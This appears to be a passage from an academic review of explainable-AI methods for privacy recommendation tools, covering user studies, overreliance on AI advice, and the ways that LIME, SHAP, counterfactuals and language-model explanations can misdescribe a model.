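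Ayci and colleagues cite ELVIRA, an earlier agent by Mosca and Such that explains its recommendations. It helps when several people appear in the same photo and disagree about who should see it. ELVIRA asks for each person's preferred audience and values, scores every possible audience by how well it suits each person, adds up the scores and recommends the best compromise. Its explanations come from the scoring that produced the recommendation, so nobody has to reconstruct the reasons afterwards, as they would with a neural network.

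ELVIRA can give two kinds of explanation. A *general* explanation lists the benefits of the recommended audience, for example that it protects everyone's privacy. A *contrastive* explanation compares that audience with the one the user chose and gives the drawbacks of the user's choice. Unlike a counterfactual explanation, it doesn't change the inputs.

Unlike PEAK's study, the first study of ELVIRA compared recommendations with and without explanations. Each of 64 online participants imagined being a person in three photos, which produced 192 disagreements with two simulated people. For each disagreement, participants saw and rated the recommendation without a reason, with a general explanation and with a contrastive one. Both explanations scored higher than the recommendation alone on all eight questions, but neither was clearly better overall. People tended to prefer the general explanation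 when the recommendation matched their own choice and the contrastive one when it did not, but these differences were not statistically significant on most questions.

Unsurprisingly, the recommendation without reasons was not rated highest. Several of the questions were about whether the output gave enough detail about how the tool worked or helped people understand it, and a version with no reasons is bound to score badly on those, especially next to two versions that have them. The result shows that people notice and welcome reasons, but not that the reasons improved their choices.

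A second study measured how likely people were to accept the recommendations. Each of the 335 participants was assigned to ELVIRA or one of three other systems and judged six photos. The first of these other systems based its recommendations only on people's practical gains and losses from sharing, the second only on their values, and the third applied the uploader's choice, as Facebook does. Participants were more willing to accept ELVIRA's recommendations than those of the first and third systems, though the differences were small. Overall, they accepted the values-based system's recommendations about as readily as ELVIRA's. They were clearly more satisfied with ELVIRA's output than with any other system's.

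The study can't isolate the effect of explanations because the four systems differed in their recommendations as well as their reasons. Still, the comparison with the values-based system suggests that an explanation can make people happier with a tool without making them much more likely to follow it, so satisfaction is a poor substitute for measuring decisions. A small effect on decisions is not bad news for a privacy tool, since people already accept most suggestions that come without reasons.

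### Language models that explain privacy risks

Newer tools use a language model both to assess a privacy risk and to explain the assessment. PRISMe, a browser extension, has GPT-4o rate a website's privacy policy from 1 to 5 on several criteria and briefly explain each score. Users can also ask questions in a chat. *You don’t need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way* (2025) reports a study in which 22 people from varied backgrounds used PRISMe to explore the policies of PayPal and a news website, compare four online bookshops, and then check websites of their choice. The paper concludes that such a tool can be a great help to users who know little about privacy risks.

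Freiberger and colleagues later examined participants' comments on the explanations from these sessions and from interviews. Participants found the explanations helpful, but some complained that they were too generic and sounded much the same for good and bad ratings. The model also interpreted similar criteria differently from one policy to the next, and its explanation of a rating sometimes conflicted with its answers in the chat. Some participants wanted to see the policy passage that justified a rating.

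The most serious complaint is that the explanations were generic, because an explanation that would fit either rating cannot help people notice a wrong rating. It may still make people feel informed, which would explain why participants called the explanations helpful.

A language model's explanation of its own rating also differs from the post hoc explanations in the previous sections, because no separate procedure examines how the model arrived at the rating. Freiberger and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, regard such texts as rationalisations that don't necessarily reflect what happened inside the model. LIME and Shapley values are based on runs of the model, though they may approximate it badly.

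Freiberger and colleagues divide the participants into three groups. "Targeted explorers" knew something about data protection and inspected the ratings critically, "novice explorers" knew little but took their time, and "information minimalists" wanted a quick summary. The researchers suspect that a convincing justification for a wrong rating is more likely to mislead the novices and the minimalists. They have not tested this, and with 22 people the groups would be very small. Their suspicion would be worth testing on a setting predictor, because information minimalists are probably the people most attracted to a tool that fills in 75 settings for them.

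*Imago Obscura* (Monteiro, Wu and Das, 2025) describes an image editor that warns people about privacy risks in their photos. The user says why they want to share a photo and what worries them. GPT-4o then lists possible risks, along with the part of the photo that causes each one, who might exploit it and how serious it is. In one example, it warns that a view of the city through a window could reveal where the user lives. The editor also offers to blur, remove or replace the risky part.

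This study came closer to real decisions than the others. Fifteen participants each brought four of their own photos, two they had shared online and two they had held back because of privacy concerns. They rated each photo before and after using the tool. Average perceived risk fell by 2.26 points on a five-point scale for the photos they had held back but hardly changed for those they had shared. Participants also said the tool made them more aware of privacy risks (4.53 out of 5) and helped them make informed decisions (4.28).

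Some of these reactions look like real learning. One participant had posted a photo with other people in the background, one of whom cared a lot about privacy, and said they would blur those people if they shared it again. Others noticed flags, logos or buildings that could reveal a location.

The fall in perceived risk is harder to interpret. Every participant used a tool that both explained risks and removed them, so the explanations may have contributed little to the change. Perceived risk can also fall further than actual risk. In a separate technical test, the tool identified about 70 per cent of sensitive objects correctly and judged severity correctly about 73 per cent of the time. Monteiro and colleagues report that some participants became more confident about sharing because they believed the tool had dealt with every risk, while others expected to share fewer photos. The researchers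 see a possible danger of overreliance in both reactions. A list of explained risks may be especially likely to cause overreliance, because people can check the risks on the list but are not reminded of those it omits.

### Measures and comparisons

| Tool | What it explained | Participants | What researchers measured | Comparison without explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEAK | A random forest's label for a photo | 45 | Ratings of detail, satisfaction and understanding | None |
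| ELVIRA, first study | A compromise on who sees a group photo | 64 | Satisfaction | Yes, shown side by side |
| ELVIRA, second study | The same | 335 | Willingness to accept, and satisfaction | Only with different recommendations |
| PRISMe | A language model's rating of a privacy policy | 22 | Comments and interviews | None |
| Imago Obscura | Risks that a language model found in the user's own photos | 15 | Ratings before and after use | None |

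The outcomes in the table are all opinions or stated intentions. None of the researchers planted wrong suggestions and counted how many people caught them, although the experiment with slanted suggestions would have allowed it. This is partly because privacy decisions have no agreed right answer. Researchers could instead start by collecting decisions people have already made, such as whether to share the photos in *Imago Obscura*. They could then show people suggestions that match some of those decisions and contradict others, and test whether an explanation changes which suggestions people reject.

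### The gap for neural networks and support vector machines

Developers have built privacy predictors that explain a neural network's output, but have not tested the explanations on users. In *Explainable and Personalized Privacy Prediction*, Dammu, Chalamala and Singh (2021) use four pretrained networks to detect objects in a photo, recognise the location, count people and check for nudity. A four-layer network then uses the resulting 456 numbers to label the photo as private or public. It correctly labelled 86.4 per cent of a test set in which three-quarters of the photos were public.

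Dammu and colleagues argue that people need explanations because they would otherwise dismiss a correct warning as a mistake when they have overlooked a detail, such as a computer screen in the background. This is plausible, but they support it with example photos instead of a user study. Their explanations use a template to put the detectors' findings into words, for instance that the photo shows one person indoors in a public venue, but don't show which findings affected the label. The number of people could have no effect on the final network's output, and the explanation would still mention it. A feature attribution for the final network would show which findings mattered.

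The system uses another kind of explanation once a user starts correcting its labels. If someone marks a photo of a computer screen as private, the system treats similar photos as private from then on and shows the corrected photo as the explanation. The same approach suits an SVM, because its score depends on similarity to support vectors. A setting predictor could display, "We suggest 'allow' because your answers resemble those of this person, who allowed sharing."

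Showing users the support vectors would create a privacy problem, because those are other people's answers. Baron and Musolesi (2017), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Privacy-Preserving Pervasive Systems*, say an explanation should not expose other users' data, and suggest obscuring or aggregating it. They propose a system that warns people what others could infer from their location and online activity. For a linear SVM, they suggest ranking the inputs by weight, which reveals no individual's data. With a radial basis function kernel, a tool would have to use a feature attribution or a counterfactual, or describe a group of similar people instead of a single person.

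## Do explanations help lay users understand or decide in other domains?

Most studies of explained privacy decisions asked people what they thought of an explanation. Researchers in other fields have more often tested what people can do with one, usually on tasks with a known right answer, such as predicting whether a student will drop out or spotting a fake hotel review. Together, their experiments distinguish four outcomes that are easy to confuse: satisfaction, understanding, decision accuracy and appropriate reliance.

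### How researchers measure the four outcomes

Researchers measure *satisfaction*, or how much people like an explanation, with ratings, as in the study of the photo assistant PEAK. They can also use ratings to measure *understanding*, but these only show whether people feel that they understand. To test actual understanding, researchers have to ask questions with right answers, such as which input mattered most, or use forward simulation.

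People's sense of how well they understand an explanation can differ from how well they do when tested on it. Wetzel (2025), in *Pairwise Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Models on Tabular Data*, showed crowd workers explanations of a model that predicts life satisfaction, including some from SHAP, the family of Shapley-value methods that includes KernelSHAP. People with more education thought they understood the explanations better, but they did no better on the test questions. People also felt they understood a new method that turns SHAP values into a kind of map, but test scores for it were lower than for standard SHAP. Wetzel accepted only 94 of 129 submissions and tested understanding of each method with a single multiple-choice question, so small differences between methods mean little.

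*Decision accuracy* is the share of a person's final decisions that are correct. It measures how well people judge the case itself, whereas forward simulation measures how well they predict the model's output. Someone who predicts the model perfectly might still repeat all of its mistakes.

*Appropriate reliance* means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured it. In 20 of them, people made a decision, saw the AI's advice and then decided again. Researchers can then calculate two shares:

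relative AI reliance = among cases where the person was wrong and the advice right, the share in which they switched

relative self-reliance = among cases where the person was right and the advice wrong, the share in which they kept their answer

Someone who always follows the advice has a relative AI reliance of 100 per cent and a relative self-reliance of zero.

An explanation can raise people's accuracy while making overreliance worse. Suppose an AI advises on 100 yes-or-no decisions and gives correct advice on 80 of them. A person who follows 70 per cent of its advice, good or bad, makes 62 correct decisions, 56 by following good advice and 6 by rejecting bad advice. If an explanation raises the share to 85 per cent, again for good and bad advice alike, the person makes 71 correct decisions but accepts 17 of the 20 wrong suggestions instead of 14. Trust ratings wouldn't reveal this problem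 either, because, as Raees and Papangelis point out, people may trust a system highly just because it agrees with them.

### Can people predict a model from LIME and SHAP charts?

*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) compared LIME and SHAP on a model much like a setting predictor. A small neural network took five facts about an apartment in Boston and classed its price as low, medium or high. The 46 participants were not lay people, since all had experience in machine learning or data science, but only 12 had used explanation methods like these. The study randomly gave 24 participants LIME charts and 22 SHAP charts.

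The researchers replaced the input names with codes such as F1 because people in a trial run had relied on their existing beliefs about things like crime rates instead of reading the charts. A privacy tool can't hide its questions this way, so its users' beliefs will probably affect how they read a chart too.

Participants studied explanations for three apartments that the network had classified as low-price. They then answered questions about two more apartments in the same class, such as which inputs had the most influence. They gained 2 points for a right answer, lost 1 for a wrong one, and got 0 for "I do not know". The average total was 13.73 for SHAP and 11.42 for LIME, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

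One of these apartments was far from the boundary between classes, so the network's prediction was more certain for it than for the other. SHAP users averaged 8.18 points on that apartment but only 5.55 on the one closer to the boundary. LIME users averaged 5.42 and 6.00, respectively. Lack of practice can't explain the drop for SHAP, because users saw the apartment near the boundary second. But there was only one apartment of each kind, so something else about the second one may have made its SHAP charts harder to apply. If the result holds more generally, SHAP charts are hardest to use when the network is least certain, which is when users most need to check its suggestions.

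Participants were also poor judges of their own performance. Jalali and colleagues asked 20 of them which apartment had been harder, and 15 chose the one far from the boundary. None of those 15 had answered the questions about the other apartment correctly.

In a forward simulation, participants saw explanations of one apartment from each price class and predicted the network's output for two new apartments, both of which the network had misclassified. They were right in 15 of 44 answers with SHAP (34 per cent) and 20 of 48 with LIME (42 per cent), not much better than guessing among three classes. Many SHAP users gave the apartment's true class instead of the network's prediction.

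Jalali and colleagues then added explanations of counterfactual cases and of cases that the network had got wrong, all close to the boundary. Correct predictions rose to 23 of 44 with SHAP (52 per cent) and 31 of 48 with LIME (65 per cent). Practice may account for some of this big improvement, because participants were making predictions about the same two apartments again and no group got a second try without the extra explanations. We also can't separate the effect of the counterfactuals from that of the network's mistakes. Every participant had a chart, so we don't know whether any of the charts were better than no chart.

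Part of the difficulty came from the scale of the SHAP charts, which changed from case to case. A long bar in one chart could stand for a smaller contribution than a short bar in another, and this misled several participants. A tool can avoid the problem by using a fixed scale.

### What do people like in counterfactuals and written explanations?

Programs that search for counterfactuals usually prioritize small changes to few inputs, on the assumption that people will find these most useful. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) checked whether such properties match people's ratings. They asked 167 online participants to rate 85 counterfactuals for models that predict whether a mushroom is edible, how obese a person is, or whether a patient has heart disease. Each counterfactual got about 24 sets of ratings on five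 qualities, including understandability, plausibility and satisfaction.

The researchers compared these ratings with seven automatic measures, such as the number of changed inputs and the total size of the change. Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the "trust score" correlated significantly with the combined rating. This score measures how much closer the changed case is to its new class than to any other. The correlation was 0.307, so the score accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in ratings. The other six correlations were all smaller than 0.1.

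Preferences also depended on the topic. For mushrooms, people seemed to prefer fewer and smaller changes, with correlations between −0.38 and −0.64. For obesity, they seemed to prefer changes to more varied or more important inputs (0.37 to 0.52), and for heart disease no measure had a significant correlation. The direction of these preferences is less certain than the difference between topics, because 1 was the best rating and the paper does not mention reversing the scale. With only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per topic, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations.

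The ratings of the five qualities were so closely correlated that Liedeker and colleagues merged them into one score. Asking people whether an explanation is understandable may therefore measure little more than whether they like it. The same could be true of PEAK's separate ratings for detail, satisfaction and understanding.

Adding text to a chart seems to raise ratings of how understandable it is. Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025), in *ContextualSHAP*, tested this with a model that predicts liver disease from blood tests. Five lay people and two doctors rated a SHAP chart alone, the chart with a language model's description, and the chart with a description the language model wrote after also receiving background on the inputs and the prediction model's purpose. The lay people's average ratings of understandability were 1.55, 2.64 and 3.28 out of 5, and the doctors' were 3.25, 3.9 and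 4.2.

This evidence is suggestive at most, because only five lay people took part and none of them took a test. The text also includes much that is not in the chart, such as the fact that high levels of a certain enzyme might indicate liver damage. Readers may learn something about the liver from this and feel that they understand the model. In a privacy tool, a similar text might usefully explain why location data is sensitive without explaining why the model made its suggestion.

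### Do explanations make decisions more accurate?

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is the best recent summary. This meta-analysis combines 33 experiments from 27 articles in which people chose between options on tasks with a correct answer. About 7,700 participants were included in the comparison of AI advice with and without explanations, and about 4,600 in the comparison of explained advice with no help.

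Haag reports standardised mean differences, each of which is the difference in average accuracy between two groups divided by the standard deviation of individual accuracy.

| Comparison | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained advice against advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| – experiments with low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
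| – experiments with high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| – feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| – examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| – counterfactuals (including anchors) | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Explained advice is clearly better than no help, but most of the benefit comes from the advice rather than the explanation. If individual accuracy had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, explained advice would add about 8 points to unaided accuracy, or six more correct decisions in 75. Adding explanations to existing advice would add 1.4 points, or one more correct decision in 75.

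Even that may overstate the benefit. Effects were smaller in the better experiments, and when Haag left out experiments with a high risk of bias, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. Counterfactuals did worst on average, but the differences between types of explanation could easily be due to chance. Haag also excluded forward simulations and experiments that showed explanations only after a decision, so we can't conclude from the result whether explanations help people understand a model or learn from it.

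Explanations clearly help with some tasks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment on detecting deceptive texts, in which all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. People are bad at this sort of task. In the fake hotel review data that *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyses, people working alone were right 51.1 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. An explanation may give them clues they would never have found. Someone choosing privacy settings is in nearly the opposite position, because they have information about their own preferences that the model lacks.

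*Beyond AI advice* also compares explained advice with a procedure in which people and the AI judge each case independently and a human tie-break settles disagreements. The procedure was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons, but it did worse on the hotel reviews, where the tie-breaks were close to guesses. Nobody else can break a tie about a user's own preferences, but a privacy tool could still keep the two judgments independent by asking the user to choose a few settings before it shows its suggestions for them.

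### Overreliance and the cost of checking

Earlier experiments made overreliance on AI advice a major worry. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) cite a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations led people to accept more wrong advice without improving how well people and AI performed together.

A newer experiment suggests that an explanation's format matters as well as its content. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed responses from 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. The AI was right in 11 of 15 cases. One group saw no explanation, and the others saw feature attributions as coloured highlights, a bar chart or text. Accuracy rose from 65.5 per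 cent before the suggestion to 72.3 per cent after it, about what participants would have achieved by always following the AI.

When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer in 48 per cent of the cases where it was right (relative AI reliance) and 34 per cent of those where it was wrong (a relative self-reliance of 66 per cent). People with no experience of AI found text explanations especially persuasive, which swayed them almost as often when the AI was wrong (73.3 per cent) as when it was right (76.7 per cent). Text explanations persuaded people with experience in 36.9 per cent of cases when the AI was wrong and 51.1 per cent when it was right.

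These figures come from an exploratory analysis. The groups with text and bar charts also took part in a later round with a different AI of the same accuracy, so we can't attribute the whole difference from the other groups to format. But the small gap between 73.3 and 76.7 per cent doesn't depend on that comparison, and it means the text hardly helped beginners tell good suggestions from bad ones.

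Most participants did not read the explanations closely. They spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation in 44.8 per cent of cases, and 87 per cent of participants missed an instruction that the researchers hid in one explanation. The AI agreed with everyone's first choice in that case, so they had little reason to read on. Participants generally took about half as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with them.

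Skimming an explanation can be sensible. Raees and Papangelis describe research in which people weigh the effort of checking against the value of a correct answer. Most of us would check an email to our boss more carefully than a program's guess about the mood of a tweet. An explanation can reduce overreliance if it makes mistakes easier to find. If an AI recommends a route as the shortest, a map of the route may quickly reveal a shorter one, but a list of the factors the AI considered won't help anyone check.

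In the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the methods that improved appropriate reliance included second opinions, explanations that derive the output from stated rules, and designs that force people to think before accepting advice. Feature attributions and examples had no clear effect. Spillner and colleagues summarise a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which designs that made people think, such as having them decide first, reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but participants liked these designs less.

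Explanations that use examples may do harm. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites a stock-trading experiment in which the AI sometimes gave wrong advice with high confidence. People followed this advice more often when the explanation used examples than when it used features or rules. This is a reason to be cautious about explaining an SVM's suggestion by showing a similar person who allowed sharing. Even if the two people are similar, the user still has to work out whether they want the same thing.

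### Narratives written and judged by language models

Language models can turn SHAP values into fluent paragraphs that are rated highly for clarity. Lukassen and colleagues tested whether these paragraphs are also useful. The study's main limitation is that it used two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, as judges in place of lay readers. Both models are now old, and people may react differently anyway.

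The judges saw forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use and made 2,730 judgments across five tasks, with and without a narrative. The narratives did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. When the judges estimated how far off a forecast was, they were right 41.7 per cent of the time with SHAP values and performance figures, and 39.2 per cent when they also had a narrative. When they predicted how the forecast would respond to a changed input, they did slightly better with a narrative (57.9 against 53.3 per cent), but the difference could be due to chance.

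The most worrying result came when the researchers altered past consumption figures so that they no longer fitted the season, then asked the judges whether the resulting forecasts were reliable. The judges caught 30 per cent of the unreliable forecasts without a narrative, but only 15 per cent with one. The narratives described the SHAP values for these forecasts as if nothing were wrong, which may have made strange numbers look normal.

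Lukassen and colleagues also argue that text raises confidence whatever it contains. In one task, the judges' confidence averaged 3.81 out of 5 without a narrative, 3.95 with the right narrative and 3.90 with one about a different week. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that accuracy did not improve. The rise with the wrong narrative just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051), and in another task, adding even the right narrative to SHAP values and performance figures did not significantly raise confidence.

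### Which results carry over to privacy settings?

Findings about understanding carry over most easily to privacy settings. Researchers can always check what the model would suggest to someone else, even if the suggestion has no outside correct answer. They could therefore repeat the forward simulation by Jalali and colleagues almost unchanged, using a model that predicts privacy settings. Lay users would probably find it harder than data scientists did. Showing users cases near the model's decision boundary is the most promising idea to test.

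Text probably also persuades beginners who are choosing privacy settings, since fluent writing about cookies is unlikely to be easier to resist than fluent writing about students' grades. A written explanation needs testing on bad suggestions before anyone offers it to these beginners.

Results on decision accuracy are harder to transfer to privacy settings. In Haag's experiments, an outside record determined which decisions were correct, while Groschupp and colleagues used people's own unaided choices as the standard. By that standard, explanations could have a larger effect than 0.09 if they show users where to apply what they know about themselves. The effect could also be smaller, because a single privacy setting rarely seems worth much effort. The median final decision in the experiment by Spillner and colleagues took 5.9 seconds. At that speed, a user would need more than seven minutes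 for 75 suggestions, which is long for a tool meant to save time.

Practice is unlikely to help people much with choosing privacy settings, because they get little feedback. Someone who shares their location with too many companies may never find out that the setting was wrong for them. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) identifies ten studies that did tell participants how well they were doing, on tasks such as screening baggage or sorting recyclables. Such feedback gives people a chance to learn which suggestions to doubt.

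## How can an explanation misdescribe the model?

Most of the experiments in the previous section tested whether people could use an explanation, on the assumption that it described the model well. That assumption is often wrong. Some explanations are inaccurate because of the way a procedure samples the model's behaviour, while others give an accurate number that measures something other than what the user wants to know. Both problems can occur without bad intent, but a provider can also manipulate explanations to mislead users.

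### Random copies and the width of the neighbourhood

LIME fits its weighted sum to randomly altered copies of a case, so two runs on the same user and model usually give slightly different weights. When two inputs have similar weights, this can change which one ranks higher. Suppose a tool applies LIME to the toy SVM, draws its copies from the 25 possible combinations of answers, and counts them all equally. If it used every combination, cookies and location would both get a weight of 0.956, because the SVM's formula treats the two answers alike. With 100 random copies, chance moves each weight by roughly 0.01, so one answer ranks above the other. A second run reverses the order half the time, so a user who reloads the page could see a different "most important answer".

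Using four times as many copies halves the typical error. Fixing the random seed also makes repeated runs agree, but it hides the uncertainty without reducing it. A tool with five questions can do better by running the model on all 7,776 combinations of answers, which eliminates sampling error. Models with many more inputs have too many combinations for this.

Adding more copies does not determine how wide the neighbourhood should be. In an extremely narrow neighbourhood, LIME's weights for the user at (1, 0.5) are the local slopes, 0.573 for cookies and 1.065 for location. The gap closes as the neighbourhood widens, until the two weights are equal at 0.956. Each pair of weights describes the toy SVM correctly at some scale. A sensible width for a privacy tool would match the changes people can make, such as one step on the rating scale.

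### Answers that no user would give

Most procedures measure an input's contribution by running the model on mixtures of different people's answers. Suppose two questions are so similar that everyone gives the same answer to both. Half of all people answer 1 and half answer 0. The model uses only the first answer, which it returns as its score. For someone who answered 1, a Shapley calculation that fills in each missing answer independently gives the first question 0.5 and the second 0, which accurately describes the model.

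But the calculation also runs the model on a combination of answers that nobody gives, 1 to one question and 0 to the other, so the training data did not constrain the model's output there. A second model whose score is the second answer would make the same suggestion to every real user, but its attributions would be reversed, with 0 for the first answer and 0.5 for the second.

The calculation can avoid creating people who couldn't exist by filling in missing answers only from people who match on the answers it keeps. Both questions then get 0.25, whichever model the tool uses, so the explanation credits a question that the model ignores. Janzing, Minorics and Bloebaum (2020) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that filling in answers independently of the kept ones is the right choice in principle. SHAP's developers had treated it only as an approximation to matched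 filling. Janzing and colleagues have the better case for a user who wants to know what a tool does with their answers, but the resulting explanation may depend on how the model treats people who don't exist.

A developer can reduce the problem by choosing five questions that overlap as little as possible. The tool can also check how many of its mixtures resemble a real respondent's answers. In the Japanese survey, most answers were at the low end of the scale, so many of the 7,776 combinations probably never occurred among the 10,000 respondents.

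### How the baseline changes the answer

Shapley values can change with the baseline even when the model and the case stay the same. For example, a model that multiplies two inputs, x₁ × x₂, outputs 1 for a case at (1, 1). From a baseline of (0, 0), neither input can raise the output alone, so the Shapley values are 0.5 and 0.5. From a baseline of (1, 0), the first input already has its final value and changing the second raises the output from 0 to 1, so the Shapley values are 0 and 1.

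The toy SVM shows how much the choice of baseline can affect the message to a user. The table gives the exact Shapley values for the user at (1, 0.5), whose score is 0.392, for each of four possible baselines.

| Baseline person | Baseline score | Cookies | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would share neither (0, 0) | −0.965 | 0.925 | 0.432 |
| Undecided about both (0.5, 0.5) | −0.100 | 0.492 | 0 |
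| Would share cookies only (1, 0) | −0.100 | 0 | 0.492 |
| Happy to share both (1, 1) | 0.765 | 0 | −0.372 |

The location answer counts in favour of "allow" in two rows, against it in one, and not at all in another. All four rows are correct, but if a tool leaves out the baseline, the user can't tell which comparison it has made. Averaging over many people doesn't solve this problem, because the average depends on which people the developer included.

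Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, compared two baselines for integrated gradients, one with every input at its average and one with every input at its minimum. The minimum generally worked better for predicting what the model would do, but they stress that nobody could have known this in advance without knowing a lot about the data and the model. A tool can at least tell users what the numbers mean by naming its baseline, for example "compared with someone who is undecided about both".

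### When two methods disagree

A developer who runs several explanation procedures on one suggestion may get different rankings, as with the toy SVM's Shapley values and slopes. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed data scientists about such disagreements and compared six attribution methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). The methods often disagreed, and the data scientists tended to resolve the disagreements with rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method.

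One simple measure of agreement between two explanations is the share of their top-ranked inputs that they have in common. This share can be high by chance when there are few inputs. With five questions, two random top-three lists have 60 per cent of their entries in common on average. Stricter measures also require the shared inputs to have the same order or sign.

*Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, a blog post, takes a more relaxed view because, in its author's experience, different methods usually gave a fairly coherent picture of a model, even when theory predicted trouble. The post calls this evidence anecdotal. The evidence is also mostly about a model's overall behaviour, where errors in individual cases can average out. That averaging doesn't help someone checking a single suggestion.

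When two explanation methods disagree, the developer should first check whether they use the same baseline and the same size of change. If they do, sampling error or a poorly fitting surrogate is a likely cause. The developer shouldn't simply choose the explanation that looks more reasonable, because the surprising one might reveal a fault in the model.

### Explanations that ignore the model's parameters

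An explanation can look convincing but depend very little on what the model learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map is a feature attribution that highlights the pixels in an image that mattered most. The researchers replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. A map that describes what the network learned should then change completely. Maps of plain gradients did change, but those from guided backpropagation stayed much the same even after several layers were randomised. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals as it passes back through the network, and what remains largely traces the edges in the image, so people see the outline of the object and assume that the network recognised it.

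Privacy answers have no edges to trace, but an explanation that uses a baseline can fail in a similar way. A user at (1, 0), who is happy to share cookies but would never share location, gets "don't allow" from the toy SVM. With a baseline of (0, 0), the explanation attributes 0.865 to cookies and 0 to location. Location would get 0 whatever the SVM's parameters, because the user's answer matches the baseline. The explanation therefore gives one reason for allowing and none for refusing, although the location answer decided the suggestion, which would have been "allow" if that answer had been 0.5.

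Developers can test an explanation method by scrambling the model's parameters, or by training the model on shuffled answers, and checking that the explanations change. Passing this test shows only that the explanations depend on the model in some way. When a user's answer to an important question matches the baseline, the tool needs another baseline or a counterfactual.

### Averages that hide a small group

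Fidelity is an average over cases, so a surrogate can have high fidelity and still be wrong about everyone in a small group. Löbner and colleagues sorted the respondents in the Japanese survey into four groups by their willingness to share. The most willing group had only 38 of the 2,500 people in a test set. A surrogate that was wrong about all 38 and right about everyone else would have a fidelity of 98.5 per cent.

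Löbner and colleagues faced this problem when they measured how well their decision tree placed people in the right group. Instead of relying on overall accuracy, they calculated it for each group and took the harmonic mean:

H = K / (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_K)

Here K is the number of groups and r is the share of each group that the tree places correctly. The same formula can be used for fidelity. If a surrogate matches the black box for everyone in the three larger groups but for only 4 of the 38 people in the smallest, its overall fidelity is 98.6 per cent and its harmonic mean is 32 per cent. The ordinary mean of the four groups would be 78 per cent, so the harmonic mean shows the poor match in the smallest group much more clearly.

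The tree improved once the researchers looked at the groups separately. Their first version had a harmonic mean of 75.8 per cent and did badly on the smallest group. Adding artificial training cases for that group raised the harmonic mean to 81.7 per cent, and pruning and repairing the tree raised it to 86.6 per cent. The final tree placed 33 of the 38 people correctly.

Even this result is uncertain, because a score of 33 out of 38 people is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 73 to 94 per cent. Artificial cases can't reduce this uncertainty, since they are made from the few real ones and repeat any errors in them. Developers need to test more real people from small groups and should report how many they tested.

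### Explanations that expire after retraining

A minimal counterfactual lies right next to the model's boundary, so a small shift in the boundary can make it false. For the user at (1, 0.5), the toy SVM switches to "don't allow" if the location answer falls to 0.12. Suppose the provider retrains the model on new data and the constant b moves from −0.1 to −0.05. An answer of 0.12 then gives a score of about 0.05, so the model still suggests "allow". The answer would have to fall to about 0.06 to change the suggestion.

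Counterfactuals that go well past the boundary stay valid longer as the model is retrained. If people answer in steps of 0.25, the tool has to use a location answer of 0, which still gives "don't allow" after retraining. A developer can also retrain the model several times and keep only the counterfactuals that work in every version. The resulting statement is more durable but less tight, because it describes a larger change in the answer than is needed to change the current model's output.

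Outdated explanations are a bigger problem in lending than in privacy tools. A borrower may spend a year raising their income to meet a target that the bank's next model no longer uses, while someone choosing privacy settings acts on the explanation right away. A privacy tool still needs a new explanation whenever it updates its suggestions.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking matches the model it explains, a stable one stays the same across equally good models, and a complete one puts every pair of inputs in order. The proof assumes that training can produce equally good models that rank two inputs in opposite orders. A ranking that is both complete and stable puts the same input first for both models, so it must be wrong about one of them. The proof checker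 Lean has verified the proof.

In the simple case of the twin questions, one model relies entirely on the first question and the other on the second. The imbalance can be large even when the questions are less alike. For one type of model, boosted decision trees, the paper derives a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the attributions of two inputs with correlation ρ. At a correlation of 0.9, one input gets about five times as much credit as the other, even though they carry much the same information.

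A privacy tool can give up completeness and report the two questions as tied. It can also explain a set of retrained models together. The paper presents a method for this, called DASH, and proves that no other method of that kind can do better on one property without doing worse on another. But if the tool uses only one of those models to make suggestions, the explanation may not describe that model.

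### When an attribution is no better than a guess

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a more general limit, which applies to every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A *complete* method, in a different sense from the one above, gives contributions that add up to the difference between the case's score and the baseline's average score. A method is *linear* if, whenever the model's score is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's contribution depends only on its own function. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

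Take a model with one input, a user who answered 0.5, and a baseline of 0. Completeness forces the attribution to be f(0.5) − f(0). Now compare two models:

- Model A's score rises steadily from 0 at an answer of 0 to 0.8 at an answer of 1.
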